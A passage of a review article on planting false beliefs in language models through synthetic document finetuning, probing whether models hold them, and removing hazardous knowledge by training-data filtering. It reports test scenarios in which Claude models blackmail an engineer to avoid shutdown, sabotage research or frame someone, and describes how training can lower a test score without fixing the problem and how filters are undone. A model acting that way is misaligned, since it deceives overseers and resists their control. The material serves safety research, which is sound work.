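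Prompted models often abandoned the planted claim. For example, one planted claim was that the Kansas abortion amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, when 59% of voters had rejected it. When told to use common sense, the prompted model answered that the amendment had failed and gave its real name, "Value Them Both". The edited model also gave the true result. The model trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) repeated the false result and the amendment's invented name from its training documents. In the debate, it defended the claim by citing high rural turnout, another detail from those documents.

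A prompt may pass the earlier tests and fail these because only these give the model a reason to doubt it. When asked for a maintenance budget, the model has no reason to question the 450°F in its system prompt, so it takes that temperature as a premise and reasons well from it. Its weights still hold 350°F, though, and once an instruction casts doubt on recent information, the model can set the prompt aside and fall back on what it learned in training. After SDF, the context contains no planted claim to set aside, and the answer the model recalls has itself changed. An experiment in which instructions told Llama to pretend that a false claim was true fits this account. Llama gave the planted answers, but performed poorly once the instructions also asked it to scrutinize its reasoning.

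More time to reason didn't undo SDF either. The team planted six claims, including the one about cakes, in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. In one transcript, the model's reasoning cited 350°F as common advice, compared the two temperatures and ended with 450°F. Across the claims, the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In tests of models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models adopted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

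Argument had not substantially reduced the SDF models' support for the planted claims, but a simulated web search that returned the true account at full length did. The original model, which had never been trained on the claims, was about as easily swayed by a search result that supported the false account. Claims planted by SDF are thus about as vulnerable to a contradicting passage as ordinary knowledge is, which is a practical weakness in an agent that reads the web.

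### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

SDF is unreliable for planting egregiously false claims. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When researchers showed models the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was more likely, neither SDF nor prompting worked well at getting them to choose the egregiously false one.

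A claim's plausibility to the original model accounted for about 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most measures. The team measured plausibility as the probability the model gave to the false option in two-way multiple-choice questions. The model's own ratings of plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well.

This is probably because a basic fact is connected to many others. Forty thousand documents can change a model's answer about the law of gravity, but they leave in place most of what it learned about orbits, tides and satellites. A question that draws on that knowledge can lead the model to reject the new law. The Kansas vote has fewer such connections, and a narrow result in the other direction would fit almost everything else the model learned about American politics.

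Varied documents help plant egregious claims, within limits. One such claim was that programmers use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model supported this claim in 80% of its answers to direct questions. The share fell to 50% when training repeated 2,000 documents for the same number of steps. The model still supported the more plausible claims when trained on the smaller set.

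### Looking for the claim inside the network

A model could say 450°F while its activations still represent the statement as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe, a logistic regression that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They fitted it on 200 simple statements about subjects such as companies, artists and plants, then applied it to the planted claims. The cake claim would pass if the probe classed "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false.

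Most claims passed the probe test after either prompting or SDF, except the most egregious ones. The test should be treated with caution because prompted claims passed it even though the same prompted models dropped them when challenged. The probe may be measuring what the model accepts for the moment. Adding the instruction to doubt lowered the probe's readings more for prompted claims than for SDF ones.

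The team then built a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they hadn't planted, and searched for any single direction in the activations that separates false from true. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It caught most of the false claims, including all those as implausible as the cake temperature. It missed only SDF claims from the two most plausible classes, namely all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

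The model may still believe a planted fact that this probe flags as false. The synthetic documents use words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, and one of the features the probe relied on responds to how normal or unusual something is. The probe may have learned to detect that wording rather than falsehood.

### One model for any claim

SDF requires a new training run for each set of claims, which is slow for a tester who wants to try hundreds. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any claim placed in a tagged part of its system prompt.

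Each training example puts a claim inside the tag and follows it with a document that treats the claim as true. The model learns to predict only the document. After thousands of claims, it should have learned to treat any tagged text as established fact. Sutradhar and Roger included some true claims, since the tag would otherwise signal that its content is false. They also added ordinary conversations in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant to the question.

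Qwen3-8B was tested on claims it hadn't been trained on. One claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one question about it was how many meters above sea level Canada's capital sits. The belief rate is the share of replies that answer as though the claim were true and never name the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning.

On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

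A reply counts only if it follows the tagged claim without naming the source, and both conditions keep the starting score low. In a smaller run with 80 unseen claims, the original model followed the tagged claim in 30% of replies but did so without naming the source in only 8%. Training on 40 claims with 500 documents each raised those figures to 57% and 32%, so the model followed claims more often and named the source less often when it did.

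The unseen claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably inflates the result. The belief rate for false claims from two public datasets also grew with training but stayed lower.

On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary SDF for every class except events after the cutoff. It did less well in the push-back test, in which the user first asks whether the model is sure and then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The model passes only if it asserts the claim at the start and after both objections. On this test, the method did better than the original model with a prompt, but worse than models that had received SDF on just the claim being tested.

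### When training targets the measure

After this training, the model still sometimes wrote phrases like "the provided facts state that" before using a claim. Sutradhar and Roger added a round of reinforcement learning to stop this. A judge read the whole reply, including the reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 if the model acted on the claim without naming the tag or prompt, and 0 otherwise. The belief rate rose further and matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests.

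The reward measures nearly the same thing as the belief rate. Before this step, a reply that didn't mention the source was evidence that the model believed the claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that has absorbed a claim omits the source in 95% of replies, while one that is only following instructions omits it in 20%. The first model is then almost five times as likely to give a reply without the source. If both models are rewarded for omitting the source until each does so in 98% of replies, the ratio falls to 1, and such a reply no longer helps to tell them apart, however high the score. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that their reward could have taught the model to omit the source without changing how much it believes the claim.

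They therefore also looked for evidence that the reward had not targeted directly. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates activations in the middle of the network into words, and counted how often "false", "wrong", "mistaken" and similar words appeared. A false claim in the tag raised the count well above its normal level in the original model, but in the trained model the count stayed about as low as for true claims, both before and after reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the belief rate, though a low count could also mean that the model no longer represents doubt in those words.

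The method has not yet proved useful for its intended purpose. In scenarios that test whether a model misbehaves, putting a statement in the tag did not clearly work better than putting it in an ordinary system prompt. The small model often already acted as if it believed the ordinary prompt.

### Side effects on other answers

Planting one claim in a model can affect its responses to unrelated prompts. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to accept that an advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Without precautions, the model mentioned Relyvrio when asked for general advice on a career in healthcare policy and when writing a novel about a drug salesperson.

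This is why SDF uses the marker and the ordinary web pages. If every training document concerns one drug, a model can predict the documents better by making mentions of the drug more likely everywhere. The marker lets it learn to do this only where the marker appears, and the web pages train it on other subjects. Together they greatly reduced the unwanted mentions but didn't eliminate them. The planted claims also remained easy to detect, because the models often named them when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

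Sutradhar and Roger measured damage to a model's sense of what is real, using a test by Nutter and colleagues (2026). The test asks whether something is real or fictional and reads off the probability p that the model says "real". Over 24 real and 24 fictional things,

reality separation = average p for real things − average p for fictional things

A perfect model scores 1, and one that can't tell real things from fictional ones scores 0. Some of the fictional things are famous, such as Hogwarts, and others are new inventions, such as the Ondari River. If a model gave an average of 0.95 to real things and 0.15 to fictional ones, it would score 0.80. If training then raised the fictional average to 0.65, the score would drop to 0.30, even though the model still recognized everything real.

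Models that had received SDF on a single claim lost much of this ability, while the model trained with tagged claims kept most of it. One plausible reason is that the tagged model can link the false world to the tag, whereas ordinary SDF trains a model to accept an invented account unconditionally. Neither kind of model declined on standard tests of knowledge, science and math, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage.

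### From facts to values

Anthropic has used SDF to influence how its models behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models on documents about the company's constitution for Claude and on stories about AI systems that behave well. One test puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. The best mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

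Kutasov and colleagues converted the same material into conversations for comparison. The model learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from conversations, but the gap was smaller for open questions about its values. Models that recalled more of the document also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

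They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations, and the choice of examples made a large difference to how often it misbehaved. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| The model resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 | 15 |
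| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 | about 1 |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

In the last row's examples, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so they are very different from the tests. These examples matched the best result with 1/28 of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. Examples that resembled the tests had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

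The narrow effect came from the most obvious approach, training on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues consider that approach risky because it lowers the score on the test that would have revealed the problem but does little about the problem itself. Their best results show that broader change is possible on the tests they had, but not that it is typical. The blackmail rate after the document training was still high, at 19%.

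Documents about a model's values, such as one saying that Claude doesn't blackmail people, have an advantage over the cake claim because they become more accurate as the training succeeds. Training can't make 450°F the right temperature, so the cake claim will always conflict with other facts the model has learned.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Slocum and colleagues use the word "belief" on functional grounds, drawing on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett. If a model applies a claim in unrelated tasks, defends it against objections and represents it much as it represents true statements, then treating the claim as a belief lets us predict what the model will do. Sutradhar and Roger are more cautious and say that by "believes" they mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claim.

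*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing a believer. It describes models as having "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs that researchers could check. As a partial remedy, it suggests planting harmful beliefs, because a model might refuse to role-play them.

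Some evidence suggests that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend. Slocum and colleagues put models in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend abandoned subtle claims and false accounts of past events much more often than an SDF model did. The researchers also trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. Training a model to pretend therefore had a different result from SDF.

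However, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) conclude in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that some prompts may also really change what a model believes, and that plausible prompts seem more likely to. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this identity without strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. The effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Other tests cast the model in openly dramatic roles, such as a secret service agent, and telling it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity.

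The word "belief" fits the Kansas claim after SDF fairly well, because the claim survived almost everything except a detailed document, and such documents also change what models say about real facts. It fits the false law of gravity badly, because a model that calculates with the law but rejects it when asked to criticize it has no single belief about it. A researcher who reported only one of these results would mislead readers about the other.

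The same problem affects what a model learns about itself. After the constitution training, the model answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what it thinks itself. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

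## Removing a subject from the training data

The synthetic-document experiments added claims to a finished model, but removing knowledge from one is harder. Researchers have tried unlearning, but a little further training usually brings the knowledge back. This is a serious weakness in open-weight models, because their developers can't recall the copies or stop people from training them further. Data filtering removes the relevant text before training starts. Models trained only on old text lack everything written after a certain date, whereas the studies below leave out a single subject.

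In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. The team came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

### Two stages of filtering

The researchers started from scientific papers that experts had selected as related to biological threats. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from these papers, about 6,000 according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers. The filter then worked in two stages:

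1. **Word list.** A program searches every document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training data. Nearly 92% of the documents passed at this stage.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to concern the unwanted subject. The filter drops those above a set threshold.

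The word list is fast but imprecise, and the classifier keeps harmless documents that happen to contain the terms in the training data. Running both stages on all the data took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list caught. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but used both the word list and the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more specialist text. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, and the models differed only in their training data.

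O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about background knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Many of the original questions could be answered without this knowledge, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on both versions and on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on each of the three tests.

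| Training data | Threat-related, multiple choice | Threat-related, answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to about the level of guessing when they rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, however, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Filtering did little harm to general ability, as the average score on four general tests fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose by almost two points with the weak one.

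### How much further training the models withstood

The team then trained the models on the kind of papers the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often fewer.

One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on an unwanted subject. It worked about as well as filtering until the model was trained further, and then the model's scores quickly returned to the level of the unprotected model. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, so a company adapting the model could remove the safeguard by accident. Training on the same articles did not affect the filtered models.

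O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't much, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain. The dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they cover fairly harmless material. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation for one of these training runs costs about $50.

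### Why filtering lasts longer

Training a model to refuse questions about a subject leaves the knowledge in its weights. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge, but often only suppresses it. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities intact. A little more training can remove the wrapper. A model that was never trained on the subject has no suppressed knowledge to recover, so it has to learn the material.

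The filtered models did improve with further training, so Stephen Casper's statement, quoted by the University of Oxford, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after such training is too strong. Missing information may also explain only part of the difference. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), researchers used no new data and rewrote a model's weights in an equivalent form that gave the same outputs. This changed which of the *Deep Ignorance* models relearned the subject faster. The researchers also note that harmless text can prepare a model to learn a related harmful subject.

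Filtering appears to work better for removing facts than attitudes. Other teams have removed toxic text from training data, and some of their models became easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information, found in few documents, to answer a technical question, but can be rude or go along with a bad request without such specific information.

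The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, a method related to synthetic document finetuning, to make the models misinformed rather than just ignorant. It brought no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores on the threat-related questions. The documents may have taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better. The researchers had also rewritten papers one at a time, so the false claims probably didn't form a coherent account that a model could learn.

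### Supplying the missing knowledge in the context

Filtering limits what a model learns about a subject, but the model can still use information about it given in a prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered each question twice, once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt.

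The filtered models scored close to chance from memory, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract. A user who can find the right document, or an agent that searches the web, can therefore undo much of the filter's effect without changing the weights. *RAG-Safety-Bench* found the same weakness in ordinary models, which gave harmful answers far more often when the documents they were given contained the answer.

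Circuit breaking did better. Models trained with it often failed to answer even when given the abstract, because the training disrupts how they process the subject wherever the text comes from. Combining it with filtering also protected better against several other attacks than either method alone. But when the researchers both trained a model on the subject and supplied the abstract, every combination of defenses failed.

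How much this matters depends on how easy the document is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could read the text without the model's help, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker for a capable model, which could explain a difficult paper or combine several. O'Brien has since written in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that even aggressive filtering won't hold up as models improve. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution.

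### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole text. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention once that the method avoids food poisoning. Keeping the article teaches the model a little medicine, but dropping it removes a lot of information about farming.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, those tokens stayed in the model's input, but it wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

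The researchers measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token replacement. The model trained with tokens replaced was only as good at medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size.

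Token filtering also did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability. Scores on biology questions still fell slightly, but other sciences were unaffected. Replacing tokens was also harder to undo than a leading unlearning method. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens of further training.

Removing medicine from the training data can make a model better at recognizing medical questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse such questions. The model trained with token replacement then refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. By contrast, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-replacement model had probably learned to separate familiar words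 from unfamiliar ones. It was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily make exceptions within the removed subject.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When the team deliberately added labeling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more harmless text. Good labels are also hard to get for dangerous subjects. When Anthropic tested its own filters in 2025, it had no labeled documents, so it had to generate both the harmful and the harmless examples with language models.

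### Training against the subject

A filter gives a model no signal about the removed subject, so the model can still learn some of it from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used some of the discarded documents to push the model away from the subject while the model was still learning everything else.

Training normally adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. DETER adds a step in the opposite direction after every 50 normal ones. In simplified form:

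- normal step, on the text that was kept: θ ← θ − η∇L
- suppression step, on medical text: θ ← θ + cη∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η is the size of a normal step, and c multiplies the size of the suppression step, usually by five.

Medicine was again the subject removed. The next table shows results for models with about 1 billion weights. The first column shows how many more tokens of medical papers, in millions, each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The other columns show how much higher each model's loss on correct exam answers was than the unfiltered model's before that further training.

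| Method | Tokens needed (millions) | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression increased the number of tokens needed to more than twenty times the number for filtering alone. It raised biology loss somewhat more than filtering alone did, but much less than the other two methods. The trade-off was worse in the smallest models, which had 113 million weights. There, suppression only tripled the tokens needed and raised biology loss twice as much as filtering alone.

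The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training. That is also far below the 300 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can probably pick up the style and vocabulary of such papers well before it learns the facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with exam questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the training, the suppressed model's lead over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

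### Proteins instead of sentences

Protein language models learn from proteins, which are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters. The models learn to fill in missing letters, and scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers often release these models openly, and some have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

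Maiwald and colleagues tested that precaution by training models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and barely affected their performance on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. For nonviral proteins, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231. But a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss.

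The filter therefore did little damage to neighboring knowledge, but it was cheap to undo. Further training on the removed proteins restored the largest model's performance for less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that a shortage of suitable text would hold attackers back. That obstacle is missing here because most of the relevant protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

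### Knowledge with two uses

None of these methods can remove only the harmful use of a fact. For example, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. A filter that removes the shared knowledge protects against weapons development but makes the model less helpful to vaccine researchers. A filter that keeps it allows both uses. More accurate labels don't solve this, because the same sentence serves both purposes.

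The drawback of filtering is easier to see in the experiments with medicine. A model's failure to answer medical exam questions shows that the filter worked, but it also makes the model unsuitable for a hospital.

One solution is to give different users different models. Most people don't need a model that knows advanced virology, and the scientists who do are few enough that they could register and explain why. Training a separate model for every group would be very expensive, so researchers have suggested cheaper alternatives.

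The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use documents it is given. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company use this by connecting the model to a specialist database only when a trusted user is asking. Everyone else would use the same model without the database. Rathi and Radford suggest training the missing subject back into a copy of the filtered model. They found that most of the effect of filtering arises early in training, so a developer could do this without starting over.

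Roland and colleagues built the option into the network. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. The output of a layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the main module, the other E's are the subject modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The main module is always on. During training, virology papers always update the virology module but update the shared weights only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge ends up in the module. Switching the module off then removes most of it.

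The test used an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. With a module off, the model resisted relearning the subject from a small amount of further training about as well as a model trained on filtered data, and much better than one that had gone through unlearning. One training run replaced five because any combination of modules can be turned on or off.

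These arrangements only work while the company runs the model. Anyone who downloaded a complete GRAM model could switch on all the modules, so an open release would have to leave out the sensitive ones. Someone also has to decide which users to trust, and a mistake gives the wrong person access to the fuller model.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

A method that removes knowledge of biological threats from a model can also remove knowledge of a historical massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship, because the techniques work equally well no matter who chooses what to remove.

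Their main evidence comes from China, where rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Citing the *Financial Times*, they describe developers who remove "problematic" text from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, much like the first stage of the *Deep Ignorance* filter. Censorship can also spread without anyone deliberately filtering a model's training data. Western models have left out sensitive information when answering in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state censors had already filtered the available text in that language.

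Filtering before training is the hardest of the compared methods to misuse because it requires control of the training process, a lot of computation and considerable expertise. Editing a system prompt, as xAI did with Grok, is far easier. But filtering also has the deepest effect. Users who get a refusal at least know that the model is withholding something, whereas they may have no reason to suspect a gap if the model never learned about an event.

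The best reply is that a government can censor without these methods. It can ban foreign models, as China has, or order companies to block answers. Abandoning filtering research would therefore do little to stop censorship and would leave open-weight models with one fewer safeguard. Ball and Hackemann discuss this objection themselves and don't want safety research to stop.

The weaknesses of filtering also make it less effective for censorship. If a model lacks a well-documented historical event, a user can paste in an article about it, and someone with modest resources can train the event back into an open-weight model. These workarounds help less where the government also controls the websites people would copy from, and most users anywhere will never check whether the model is missing something.

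Ball and Hackemann therefore ask for competing models, public tests for suppressed information, and disclosure of training methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Companies currently disclose little. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged filtering hazardous biological material from the data for an open-weight model, but Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a coauthor of *Deep Ignorance*, described the big AI companies as "incredibly secretive" about this work. Her own team published its code and models but withheld the documents it had filtered out, because a collection of material a model shouldn't learn would be useful to the people the filter is meant to stop. Auditors could inspect such a collection without making it public.
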